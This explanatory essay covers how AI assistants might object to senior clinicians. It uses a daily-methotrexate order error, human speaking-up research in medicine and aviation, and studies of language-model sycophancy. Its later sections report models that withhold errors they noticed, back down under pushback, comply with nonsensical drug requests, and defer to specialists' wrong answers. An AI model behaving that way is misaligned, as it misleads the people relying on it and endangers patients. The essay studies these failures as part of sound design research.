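# Designing AI assistants that raise concerns to higher-status human decision makers

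## What it means for an AI assistant to object to a person in charge

An AI assistant often works for someone with more authority than it has, such as a physician, a manager or a pilot. Sometimes it has evidence that this person is making a mistake. Its designers have to decide whether it should raise the concern, how it should word it, and what it should do if the person listens and goes ahead anyway. The human version of this problem, in which a junior colleague sees a senior one make a mistake, is much older, and most research on it comes from medicine and aviation.

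In a hypothetical case, a senior physician treating a woman with rheumatoid arthritis orders methotrexate tablets, 7.5 mg, once daily. Methotrexate suppresses the immune system and slows cell growth, so doctors use it for both arthritis and some cancers. An AI assistant built on a language model reads the order before it goes to the pharmacy.

Patients with arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week. The FDA's *Methotrexate tablets, for oral use*, the US label as revised in May 2026, gives a starting dose for rheumatoid arthritis of 7.5 mg once weekly and carries a boxed warning that mistaken daily use has killed patients. Taking that dose every day would total 52.5 mg a week, and the label warns that the risk of serious harm, including bone marrow suppression, increases above 20 mg a week. New Zealand's regulator gives the same weekly rule in Medsafe's *Spotlight on oral weekly methotrexate*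 (2025). The UK regulator, the MHRA, reports in *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020) that such errors occur at every step of treatment, including prescribing, so patients are not the only ones who make them. The MHRA knew of 11 UK reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between January 2006 and July 2020, so the error is either rare or rarely reported.

Some cancer regimens do require daily methotrexate, as the MHRA notes, and the FDA label has a lymphoma regimen of 2.5 mg two to four times a week. Whether an order for "methotrexate, once daily" is wrong therefore depends on the diagnosis. For this reason, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024), a patient-safety organisation, advises hospitals to make weekly dosing the default in their ordering software and to block every daily order until someone verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis.

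A hospital that follows this advice hardly needs an AI to catch this particular error. But ISMP's guidance deals with pharmacies that receive many prescriptions from outside systems they cannot control, and nobody can write a rule in advance for every mistake. Methotrexate is a useful example mainly because the right answer is easy to check.

### Voice, silence, objection and refusal

Organisational researchers use the word *voice* to mean choosing to raise a concern, a problem or a suspected error with someone able to act on it. *Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from Morrison, who calls such communication "informal and discretionary". The listener must be able to act, so an assistant that records its doubt about the methotrexate in a log nobody reads has not used voice. The speaker must also have had a choice. A nurse makes that choice alone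 and on the spot, whereas an assistant's designers make much of it beforehand, when they decide which discrepancies should produce a message.

*Silence* means holding a relevant concern and not expressing it. *Opportunities for nurses to address employee voice in health care providers* points out that staying silent implies awareness of the issue. An assistant that never compares the dosing frequency with the diagnosis has failed to notice the error, which is a different fault. An assistant is silent if its working notes record that daily dosing is wrong for arthritis but its reply to the physician leaves this out. In both cases the physician sees an order go through without comment, but the first assistant needs better error detection, while the second needs to report what it has already found.

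*I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, sorts people's reasons for staying silent into resignation (nothing will change) and fear (speaking up will harm me). An assistant has no career to protect, but language models have a failing with a similar result, *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or please the user even when that makes them less accurate. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, contrary to the company's published specification for its models. In the methotrexate case, a sycophantic assistant would query the order, hear the physician answer "I've prescribed this for twenty years", then apologise and drop the point, though nothing about the dose had changed. If the physician had instead answered that the patient also has a lymphoma and the order belongs to her cancer treatment, dropping the point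 might well be correct, because the physician would have supplied the fact needed to judge the order.

The physician's twenty years of experience create an *authority gradient*, a difference in rank between two people working together that makes it harder for the junior to challenge the senior. Researchers first defined it in aviation, where seniority hindered communication between pilots and co-pilots. The Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* then introduced it to medicine, according to *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*. *Authority Gradients*, an aviation-safety article, calls the gradient steep where one person holds most of the power and shallow where others share it. An assistant is at the bottom of a very steep gradient by design, since the physician can close the window. But these sources describe people, so researchers would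 have to test whether rank affects a model's output as it affects a resident's behaviour.

An *objection* is a statement that a decision may be wrong, and it leaves the decision with the person in charge. The assistant tells the physician that the order is for daily methotrexate but the dose for arthritis is weekly, asks which was intended, and passes on whatever the physician confirms. A *refusal* is declining to carry out the instruction, so the assistant would not transmit the order. ISMP's block falls somewhere between the two, because it stops the order until someone verifies the diagnosis.

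Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, allows for both objection and refusal. If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns and should then attempt the fix the user's way. If Anthropic itself asks for something that seems seriously wrong, Claude may act as a conscientious objector and decline. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that most cooperative AI systems are too rigidly obedient, even where obedience is unsafe, and that they should be able to disobey within limits, not just object.

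An assistant that objects once and then complies is much easier to defend when the disagreement is over coding style than when it is over a possibly fatal dose. Anthropic ties deference to a user's right to decide things within "their own life and purview", and a programmer who insists on an ugly bug fix bears most of the consequences. A physician who writes a prescription is also acting within their purview, but the patient takes the drug and is not in the conversation.

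### Rank and knowledge

Even among people, the person with authority is often, but not always, the one who knows best. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a review, notes that trainees are often the doctors most continuously at the bedside, yet have limited power to decide. An AI assistant is a more extreme case because it may have access to the dosing rules for thousands of drugs and the patient's entire record, but has no authority over the drug order.

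Information from a low-status source can affect a decision only if it reaches the person deciding. Bienefeld and colleagues observed 180 intensive-care physicians and nurses, in 45 teams of four, as they treated a simulated patient with an AI-controlled ventilator. The ventilator could not raise concerns itself, so a team member had to use its information to speak up. Consulting the ventilator was directly followed by someone contradicting the current course more often than chance would predict in the higher-performing teams (z = 5.09, with values above 1.96 significant), but not in the lower-performing teams (z = 0.87). The study was observational, so it does not establish whether speaking up made the teams better or whether better teams speak up more. Unlike the ventilator, a language-model assistant can raise a concern with the physician directly.

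The person in charge may also know something the assistant doesn't. The assistant is very likely right about how often arthritis patients take methotrexate, but the physician may have just learned from the laboratory that this patient has cancer, which the record won't show until tomorrow. Asking which of them knows more in general is therefore not much use, because the assistant may be better informed on the very point it is objecting to and still lack the fact that justifies the order.

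Responsibility is part of the reason the decision should stay with the physician even when the assistant has better information. In *What Is Teamwork?*, a nurse on a neonatal resuscitation team describes speaking up for the patient and offering an opinion while accepting that someone else makes the final decision. People separate advising from deciding even more sharply when the adviser is a machine. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), students thought an AI could challenge a team without the personal baggage of a human member, but gave its judgments less weight because it could not answer for the result. Office workers in *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) insisted on keeping the power to decide, and one said that deciding is what employees are paid for. These two studies of opinion were small and from outside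 medicine, and the workers had their own jobs in mind. They are evidence of what people will accept from an assistant, but they don't measure which arrangement produces the fewest overdoses.

In medicine, the clinician usually already has the final say. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician as the "final filter" who accepts, rejects or revises what an AI produces, and adds that people are not always effective or consistent in that role. An assistant that correctly identifies an error in a methotrexate order has an excellent reason to object, but still has no authority to rewrite the order.

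### Four outcomes

An order is either wrong or sound, and the assistant either objects or lets it pass. That gives four outcomes.

| | The assistant objects | The assistant lets the order pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong order** (daily, for arthritis) | Real error flagged: costs a short interruption, and helps only if the physician changes the order | Real error missed: the patient may suffer bone-marrow failure, sepsis or death |
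| **Sound order** (daily, for a cancer regimen that requires it) | Sound decision wrongly challenged: costs time, may spoil a correct order, and weakens later warnings | Sound decision left alone: costs nothing |

The worst harm is the missed error, which may be even worse than the same error in a clinic with no assistant. AHRQ describes automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly, especially when it is highly reliable. A pharmacist who believes that software has already checked the order may look at it less carefully. Something similar can happen among people. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) mentions one small study suggesting that clinicians who rely on colleagues to catch their errors can come to feel less accountable for them.

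A false challenge takes only a few seconds of a physician's time, but it can harm the patient if the physician gives in. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice when one's own evidence shows that it is wrong. A physician who changed a correct daily cancer regimen to a weekly one on a machine's advice would cut the dose to a seventh of what the patient needs.

Needless objections can also harm patients they were not about, by contributing to alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue* is the decline in attention to warnings that comes from their number, repetition or low relevance. When the warnings are messages on a screen, it is usually called alert fatigue, a term that Pharmaceutical Press, a pharmacy publisher, traces back to alarms in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* describes how busy clinicians become desensitised to warnings and then ignore or mishandle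 them. After ten pointless queries about cancer regimens, a clinician may dismiss the eleventh, about an arthritis order that really is wrong, and the arthritis patient may be harmed.

An *override* is a decision to go ahead despite a warning, whether or not that decision is right. The computer records the same thing when an oncologist dismisses a mistaken query about daily methotrexate as when another physician dismisses a correct one. A high override rate could therefore mean that doctors are stubborn or that the warnings are bad, and it's impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

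Although the comparison for any single order seems to heavily favour speaking up, with a minute of irritation on one side and perhaps a life on the other, the assistant needs a rule that works for every order it reads, and most orders are presumably sound. The fourth outcome, in which the assistant leaves a sound order alone, therefore deserves more attention than it tends to get. An assistant that objected to everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of wrong orders.

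### The stages of an objection

Between the wrong order and a corrected one there are several places where an objection can fail.

1. **Noticing.** The assistant has to connect the daily frequency with the diagnosis of arthritis. If the diagnosis is missing from what it reads, it has nothing to connect.
2. **Holding to the concern.** The physician's seniority, or a confident reply, should not dislodge the concern when no new fact has come with it. This can go wrong before the assistant has written a word to the physician, and again after the first pushback.
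3. **Judging its worth.** The assistant has to weigh how likely and how serious the error is against the cost of interrupting.
4. **Expressing it.** "Please double-check the dose" and "this is a daily order for a drug that arthritis patients take weekly" come from the same concern, but only the second tells the physician what to look at.
5. **Being heard.** The physician has to read the message, take it in and reconsider. When the decision changes in response, that is *uptake*.
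6. **What follows a rejection.** If the physician overrides a well-founded objection, the assistant might comply, refuse, or try *escalation*, which means taking the unresolved concern to another person with authority to act, such as the pharmacist.

The objection leads to a corrected order only if the first five stages all succeed, so the chance of correction is the chance of noticing the problem, times the chance of holding to the concern once noticed, and so on through the fifth stage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each stage has a 90% chance of success given success at the one before. The physician then corrects the order about 59% of the time (0.9^5). If physicians instead take up only 30% of the objections that reach them, the figure falls to about 20%, and perfect detection would raise it only to about 22%. Improving the strongest stage therefore helps little while another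 is that weak.

Human teams fail at more than one of these points. Okuyama and colleagues report that health workers who are aware of a problem often either say nothing or speak up and are ignored. The second failure is starker in aviation. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) studied cockpit voice recordings in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, and according to a summary on the website Psych Safety, someone had voiced a concern in all but two of 172 accidents. The sample does not include flights on which a warning prevented an accident. Even when listeners reply, they may not have considered the concern. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) separates listeners who act on a concern or try to make sense of it from those who dismiss it or engage with it only for form's sake, as a physician does by clicking "acknowledge"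 without reading.

The multiplication makes the problem look easier than it is in one respect, because it assumes that each stage can be improved without affecting the others. In practice, improving one stage can make another worse. An assistant tuned to notice more will probably raise more false alarms, and physicians who have seen many false alarms listen less. Training a model to keep objecting when a senior user disagrees could also make it keep objecting when that user is right, as with the oncologist who really does want methotrexate every day.

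## When junior staff speak up, and when they are ignored

Hospital staff who keep quiet about one danger often speak up about another. *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation* (Niederhauser and Schwappach, 2022) surveyed 471 staff at five Swiss rehabilitation clinics about the previous four weeks. 83% had raised a safety concern at least once, and 41% had at least once chosen to keep one to themselves. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have done both. Silence must therefore depend on the situation, not only on how bold a person is. Only 32% of invited staff took part, so the exact percentages may be off. But trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain gave similar answers in *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*. There, 88.3% had had a safety concern in the past month, and more than a third had stayed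 silent in a risky situation.

### The calculation a junior makes

In Morrison's model of voice at work, speaking up is a deliberate decision. A person who wants to help considers whether speaking up is likely to have any effect and whether it is likely to get them into trouble. Okuyama and colleagues adapted the model to hospitals, where the decision also depends on how much harm the patient faces and how clear it is that something is wrong.

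These considerations fit together roughly as an inequality (the notation is a simplification, and isn't Morrison's). Let *p* be the junior's estimate of the chance that the senior really is making a mistake, *H* the harm to the patient if so, *e* the chance that speaking up will change the decision, and *C* the cost of speaking to the junior. A junior who cares as much about the patient's harm as about their own costs will speak up when

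*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

Nobody does this calculation at a bedside, but it helps explain why a resident who is confident that an order is wrong might stay silent. Suppose the resident is 90% sure and thinks there is an even chance that the senior physician will listen. The harm then counts at 45% of its full size. If the resident thinks this physician listens one time in twenty, it counts at 4.5%, and the resident may say nothing, although they are just as sure and the patient is in just as much danger. Being less sure that the order is wrong (a lower *p*) reduces the weight given to the harm and also tends to increase the personal risk of speaking (*C*), because a junior who turns out to be wrong probably suffers more for having spoken.

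Research outside medicine points to the same two weak spots. Morrison and Milliken describe a "climate of silence" in which staff share the beliefs that speaking up is not worth the effort (a low *e*) and that it is dangerous (a high *C*). Detert and Edmondson found that employees' implicit theories about how their leaders will react hold them back, whether or not the theories are accurate. So a manager who would have welcomed a question may never hear it. Both findings are cited here as reported in *Trade-offs between voice and silence* (Schwappach and Gehring, 2014), a study based on interviews with 32 doctors and nurses from seven Swiss oncology units about times when they had spoken up or kept quiet.

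*Psychological safety* is Edmondson's term for a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as speaking up. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) explain in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* that it exists at the group level and grows out of how people at work treat each other. In the inequality, it lowers *C* for the whole team. Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff in neonatal care and found more psychological safety where leaders' words and actions invited contributions and showed appreciation for them.

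Doubt that speaking up will work may keep more staff silent than fear does, though fear gets most of the attention in this literature. When Niederhauser and Schwappach gave rehabilitation staff a list of barriers, 38% chose ineffectiveness, 26% chose the presence of patients, and 25% chose the unpredictable reaction of the person causing the concern. Nurses and therapists chose ineffectiveness more often than physicians did.

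The oncology interviews give a better idea of how people reason. The interviewers avoided words like "trade-off", but several interviewees used them unprompted. One resident would stop a colleague who walked into an isolation room without protective clothing, but would not mention a missed hand disinfection, because the risk did not seem high enough. Juniors also doubted their own reading of a situation when the other person had far more experience, so rank lowered *p* as well as raising *C*. Residents expected their direct supervisor to challenge the chief, and found it nearly impossible to do so themselves when the supervisor said nothing. Nearly half of the interviewees cared whether they could predict the other person's response. One nurse found it much harder to intervene with surgeons than with the oncologists she had known for years.

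Schwappach and Gehring caution that someone who stayed silent may decide afterwards that the harm was small, in which case the careful risk assessment is partly an excuse.

### What 1,013 nurses and doctors said they would do

In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, Schwappach and Gehring (2014) sent oncology staff short descriptions of colleagues' errors and asked how likely they would be to speak up. The survey received 1,013 replies, a response rate of 65%.

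Each respondent read descriptions of four kinds of error. The researchers varied three details in each description, such as whether the person making the error was senior or junior, or whether the patient was watching. Each detail had two options, so there were eight versions of each error and 32 descriptions in all. Each respondent read one version of each error and rated the potential harm, their discomfort, the difficulty of deciding how to react, and their likelihood of speaking up, each from 1 to 7. The table gives the share who rated their likelihood of speaking up above the midpoint of 4.

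| Error | Average of the eight versions | Lowest and highest version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor fails to check a prescription | 89% | 74% and 96% |
| Colleague misses a hand disinfection | 68% | 45% and 81% |
| Nurses break a safety rule when preparing medication | 90% | 82% and 94% |
| Doctor breaks a safety rule in a lumbar puncture | 79% | 59% and 92% |

Perceived harm can't explain why hand disinfection came last. Respondents gave it an average harm rating of 5.68, against 5.67 for the unchecked prescription, but found it more uncomfortable to raise (3.85 against 3.16) and harder to decide about (3.27 against 2.43).

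In the researchers' regression, each extra point of perceived harm was associated with a rise of 0.178 in the likelihood of speaking up, rated on a seven-point scale. The likelihood fell by 0.149 for each extra point of discomfort and by 0.296 for each extra point of difficulty in judging the situation. It would therefore take about two and a half extra points of harm to offset one extra point each of discomfort and difficulty. Harm mattered slightly more per point than discomfort, but discomfort ratings varied more (standard deviations of 2.10 for discomfort and 1.41 for harm), so a typical difference in discomfort went with a change of about 0.31 in the answer, compared with about 0.25 for harm. The model accounted for only 37% of the variation in answers.

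Staff with and without managerial roles perceived almost the same amount of harm. Managers, however, had about half the odds of reporting discomfort (odds ratio 0.55) and higher odds of saying they would speak up (1.71). Being a manager had no detectable effect of its own once the regression included discomfort and difficulty. This suggests juniors recognised the danger as well as managers did, and that rank affected them mainly by making the situation feel worse and harder to judge. The rank of the person making the error also mattered in some cases. Respondents were less likely to challenge a senior doctor over the lumbar puncture (−0.332), but the seniority of the nurses who broke the medication rule had no clear effect.

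An audience also made people less likely to speak up, sometimes by enough to cancel much of the effect of a serious danger. When the unchecked prescription was for vincristine, a high-risk cancer drug, instead of a premedication, the average harm rating rose from 4.8 to 6.4. The drug's direct effect and the effect of that higher rating together raised the likelihood of speaking up by roughly 0.48, while having several other staff in the room lowered it by 0.37. For hand disinfection, the number of staff present made no difference, but an attentive patient lowered the likelihood by 0.276.

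The interviews help explain this. Twenty of the 32 interviewees said the main barrier to speaking up was reluctance to expose or humiliate a colleague in front of others. More than a third worried about the patient's trust in the person treating them. One senior doctor thought questioning the chief's authority in front of a patient did considerably more harm than one missed hand disinfection. A junior may therefore stay silent partly for the patient's sake, which the simple inequality leaves out.

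All of these percentages measure what respondents said they would do, when they had time to think and nobody was standing in front of them. Behaviour in simulations looks a good deal worse. In an anaesthesia simulation by St. Pierre and colleagues, which Schwappach and Gehring cite, nurses and residents challenged a senior doctor in only a few of the critical situations that the doctor created, which included fatal drug administrations. Self-reports can also disagree with each other. In the rehabilitation clinics, higher-ranking staff said they would be more likely to challenge a senior physician in a hypothetical case, but Niederhauser and Schwappach found no difference by rank in what staff reported having done in the past month.

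### Why a concern gets ignored

In the aviation accidents that Noort and colleagues studied, almost every crew had spoken up, so silence can't have been the whole problem. The recordings also suggest that being ignored leads to silence. According to *Are you listening*, an account of the research by the British safety-reporting service CIRAS, crew members spoke up less as an accident progressed, especially when there was evidence that others weren't listening, and spoke up more when someone acknowledged them. In terms of the inequality, each dismissal lowers *e* for the next concern. Listening also seems to reduce harm. In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) analysed 412 incidents and found that when people listened to concerns, teams regained an accurate picture of their situation and the incidents were less severe.

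How clinicians receive a correction depends partly on their profession. In *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds*, Barlow, Watson and colleagues (2023) asked 208 Australian clinicians to imagine a colleague correcting them, either for standing in an infectious patient's room without protective equipment or for moving between patients without cleaning their hands. The colleague was either polite, giving a reason and then asking a question, or abrupt and patronising. Nurses and midwives rated the polite version far more acceptable (5.02 out of 7, against 3.18), and so did allied health staff such as physiotherapists and pharmacists (5.67 against 3.54). Among doctors, the gap was smaller (4.72 against 3.94) and not statistically significant.

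Barlow and colleagues suggest that doctors may prefer shorter, sharper messages. This is possible, but only 22 doctors took part when the researchers had wanted at least 50 in each group, so doctors may well have the same preference as everyone else. The same doctors expected to respond much less respectfully to an abrupt junior than to a polite one (4.47 against 6.17), whereas a senior colleague's manner made little difference (6.00 when abrupt, 5.75 when polite). The overall interaction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). If the pattern holds up in a larger sample, senior staff can be blunt with doctors, but a junior who tries it may be ignored.

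Sometimes the listener never realises that a concern has come up. Barlow, Morse and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message*, ran 22 simulated hospital discharge rounds with 138 clinicians. Mary, a nurse who was part of the simulation, hinted that a patient who had fallen at home should not go back there without support, although the ambulance was already on its way. Afterwards, the barrier participants mentioned most often was "listening to fix", the researchers' term for listening for tasks to complete instead of trying to understand what worried Mary. One participant had been so focused on discharging the patient that Mary had to repeat herself three times before the participant stopped to think. Others blamed the unclear message, which was reasonable because the researchers had scripted Mary to hint.

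The speaker's rank affected how people received a concern. Nurses, midwives and allied health staff saw a doctor who raised a concern as giving an order rather than speaking up. Barlow and colleagues also cite a study of credit union employees in which supervisors favoured messages from higher-status staff. A low-status speaker therefore starts at a disadvantage regardless of the quality of the concern.

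### Leaders who discourage concerns without meaning to

Pack, Columbus and colleagues (2022), in *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, had 13 obstetricians in Ontario deliberately make mistakes in front of colleagues who did not know the mistakes were planned. The obstetricians answered a call for help late, misjudged the baby's position, skipped safety steps before a forceps delivery, asked for a drug that was unsafe for the patient because of her asthma, and left during the crisis. The researchers had told them to act as they might on a bad night, but not to bully anyone.

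The obstetricians expected their colleagues to challenge them, but the teams often went along with the mistakes. One obstetrician said that "nobody from the team questioned the ridiculousness that I was doing". Many obstetricians had assumed that being approachable meant not being rude. Their residents, nurses and midwives also wanted a senior doctor who was present on the ward, explained their reasoning aloud, admitted uncertainty, and went back over difficult cases with the team afterwards. One resident had seen an obstetrician who was supposed to be on call driving back into the hospital car park, and concluded that this was not someone to contact with a question.

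Pack and colleagues used the simulation to prompt discussion and did not formally analyse the videos, so there is no reliable count of how many mistakes went unchallenged. It is also unclear how quickly a leader can get junior staff to speak up by being pleasant. For *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) had a senior anaesthesiologist make incorrect decisions in a simulated airway emergency, acting hierarchically with some residents and inclusively with others. Residents struggled to challenge the senior in both conditions. But Noort and colleagues cite simulation studies in which encouragement and inclusive language from leaders increased speaking up. One possible explanation is that residents judge a senior by their long experience of seniors, which a few friendly minutes do not always outweigh.

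### Training people to speak up

Hospitals have mostly tried to solve the problem by training junior staff. O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in healthcare and found mixed results, in part because researchers measured different things. Johnson and Kimsey measured confidence, and 78% of participants believed they were better able to question people in authority after the course. O'Connor and colleagues also tested behaviour. Interns surveyed after the training were more positive about speaking up to seniors than those surveyed before it, but the training produced no significant improvement in behaviour during practical exercises.

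Trials that observe people in a simulated emergency should be more informative, but their results conflict too. Pian-Smith and colleagues taught anaesthesia residents the "two-challenge rule", a technique for questioning a decision twice, and found that the residents' challenges improved. But they had told the residents to expect opportunities to speak up and, according to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, Pian-Smith's team had hoped for much higher scores given that warning. Someone who knows that a mistake is coming will notice it more easily, and can be fairly sure that the instructors want to hear about it.

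Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, ran a stricter test, randomising 71 practising anaesthesiologists to attend a 50-minute workshop on speaking up either before a simulated operation (35 people) or after it (36). The workshop covered why and how to speak up and included role-play, according to the trial's registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*. During the operation, the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse inappropriately switched on a speakerphone, and a fellow anaesthesiologist ordered the wrong treatment for an air bubble in a vein. The workshop made no significant difference to speaking up in any of the three events. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthesiologist.

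A modest benefit could go unnoticed in a group of 71, so the result is better evidence against a large effect than against any effect. The participants' own explanations may be more useful. The hurdle they mentioned most often was uncertainty about the issue itself, and a workshop on how to challenge a colleague does little to help someone who isn't sure the colleague is wrong.

Experience may explain some of the disagreement. In *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) found that anaesthesia residents with specific training in challenging a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than residents with only general teamwork training. The participants in this trial and Pian-Smith's were trainees, whereas Raemer's had finished their training and had presumably settled into habits. But being a trainee is evidently not enough for training to work.

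In a later randomised trial, some respiratory therapy students at two colleges in Alberta played through a virtual simulation in which they had to persuade a physician to change course, while a control group did not. Two weeks later, both groups watched a senior anaesthesiologist persist with a failing attempt to insert a breathing tube. Students succeeded if they challenged the anaesthesiologist clearly and directly three times. In the simulation group, 18 of 23 succeeded, compared with 19 of 27 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

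The difference between the colleges was much larger: 19 of 20 students succeeded at one and 18 of 30 at the other. The researchers later learned that an instructor at the more successful college had emphasised and practised speaking up with students from the start of the programme. Students were not randomly assigned to that instructor, so the gap may have other causes, but it fits the idea that years of encouragement from a respected senior do more than a single exercise.

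Months later, 34 of the students did a second simulation in which a physician broke sterile procedure three times and finally retrieved a line from a rubbish bin to use on the patient. Fifteen students failed to challenge the physician effectively. On video, some of them seemed to look straight at the violation, but in the discussion afterwards they could not remember seeing it. Training in courage would not have helped these students, because they had no concern to hold back. Studies that count every missing challenge as silence therefore probably overstate how much people are afraid to speak.

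The longest-running programme of this kind is *crew resource management*, which airlines have used since the early 1980s to train crews in communication and teamwork. In the accident recordings, Noort and colleagues found that both speaking up and listening changed over the decades, but only in cultures with low *power distance*, where people are less accepting of inequality between ranks. They take this as a sign that the training was partly effective. The evidence is weaker than a trial would provide, because the comparison is historical and other things in aviation changed over the same period, but the recordings do capture real behaviour.

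### What changes when the junior is a machine

Much of *C* disappears when the junior is an AI assistant. It won't have to work a night shift with someone it has embarrassed, though sycophancy can still make it give way. If only the physician can see its message, the assistant can also avoid the audience that kept many oncology staff quiet. Designers can also have it raise concerns just as readily after the physician has dismissed earlier ones.

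This has a drawback. Fear of the personal consequences silences some juniors who are right, but it presumably also filters out many weak concerns, since a resident who is only slightly worried won't risk annoying the chief. With *C* close to zero, an assistant that followed the inequality would object whenever there was any chance of preventing any harm. The physician would then have to read all the weak objections, so designers have to raise *C* to account for that burden. Removing the fear also doesn't remove the difficulty of deciding, which had the largest weight per point in Schwappach and Gehring's survey.

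Most of the reasons for ignoring a concern lie with the listener, and there is no obvious reason they would disappear when an AI assistant raises it. A physician trying to finish a discharge can treat an assistant's message as one more task to clear, as Barlow's participants did with Mary. If supervisors give more weight to messages from high-status employees, software may do even worse than a junior nurse, though none of these studies had a machine as the speaker. The physician may also see less danger. Doctors in the vignette survey rated the potential harm of the same errors somewhat lower than nurses did (5.39 against 5.77), and that kind of disagreement doesn't depend on who raises the concern.

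The behaviour that made obstetricians approachable could also help an assistant, which needs to know the reasons for a decision even though it doesn't need reassurance. A nurse in Pack and colleagues' study complained that she usually learned a doctor's reasoning only by overhearing the doctor explain it to the patient. She said that she could respect a decision she had questioned once she knew the reasons for it. If a physician mentions the patient's lymphoma when ordering daily methotrexate, the assistant doesn't have to interrupt to ask about the dosing.

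## Why language models give way to senior people

Sycophancy in language models most likely comes from their training. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people often give high ratings to replies that agree with them.

### How training on approval can reward agreement

Developers first train a model to predict text, and it picks up most of its medical knowledge along the way. Turning it into an assistant usually involves *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which works roughly like this:

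1. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. It gives each reply a score *r*, and in the usual version the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
3. Developers adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores.

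Accuracy affects the score only as far as raters notice it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare a reply that corrects it with one that agrees. To use invented figures, say raters who know the answer pick the correction 95% of the time, while raters who don't know pick the agreeable reply 60% of the time. The agreeable reply then wins most comparisons whenever fewer than about 18% of raters know the answer. The third step can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the assistant, because it keeps pushing the assistant towards whatever scores higher.

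According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy across the RLHF-trained assistants they studied and traced it partly to biases in the human preference data (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). Developers now also train models with feedback from other AI models and rewards for answers that a computer can check, so the 2023 explanation may fit current models less well.

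One plausible reason a model would agree more with senior users is that specialists are usually right about their specialty, so giving their statements extra weight will usually make the model more accurate. Approval explains only why a model would agree with users in general. The user may not need to state a rank to get this extra weight. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researcher Eyal Klang says current systems can treat "confident medical language as true by default", so a fabricated recommendation in a discharge note can pass for standard care.

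### Silence, retreat and obedience

An assistant can fail the arthritis patient from the methotrexate example in three ways. It can notice the daily dose but never mention it, mention it but back down when the physician objects, or carry out an instruction that will harm her. A test for one of these failures may miss the others. In most experiments on rank, researchers ask a model an exam question and then see whether it changes its answer. A model that does well in these experiments may still never volunteer a concern.

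Models can stay silent and obey even when nobody pressures them. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a test of five models from OpenAI and Meta. The researchers first confirmed that the models knew which brand and generic names referred to the same drug, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. They then sent each model 50 requests that made no sense, including one for a note telling people to avoid Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen instead. The models overwhelmingly complied with these requests.

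Backing down is hard to measure because a polite reply can be mistaken for it. Alnasser and colleagues challenged 14 models in 2,310 scenarios and recorded separately whether each model apologised and whether it kept its claim. The models apologised in 33% of replies, but kept the original claim in 59% of those. Overall, they kept the claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, abandoned it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. Abandonment ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model.

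In health advice, 57% of replies deferred to another authority, often by recommending a doctor. That may be sensible for a patient, but it is a poor answer to a physician who is about to sign an order. Softening could also matter, since a busy reader may miss a hedged objection.

### The same answer from a student and a specialist

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rank in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*. They gave 308 exam-style cases, each with five possible answers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They varied one sentence in the prompt, which said that a medical student, a resident, an attending physician (a fully qualified senior doctor) or a specialist in the field had chosen a particular answer. They then compared each model's response with its response to the case alone.

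Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a clinician's conflicting answer in 3.5% of cases when the clinician was a medical student and 14.4% when the clinician was a specialist. GPT-4o's rate rose from 2.0% to 12.8%. Qwen3.7-plus was less sensitive to rank, switching in 3.1% of cases for a student and 5.8% for a specialist.

Claude Sonnet 5 answered 80.8% of the cases correctly without advice. The table shows how often it switched answers and how accurate it was when the clinician was right or wrong.

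| Source of the advice | Switched to the clinician's answer | Accuracy when the clinician was right | Accuracy when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 3.5% | 76.6% | 79.4% |
| Resident | 5.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% |
| Attending physician | 7.4% | 85.7% | 80.2% |
| Specialist | 14.4% | 89.6% | 74.9% |

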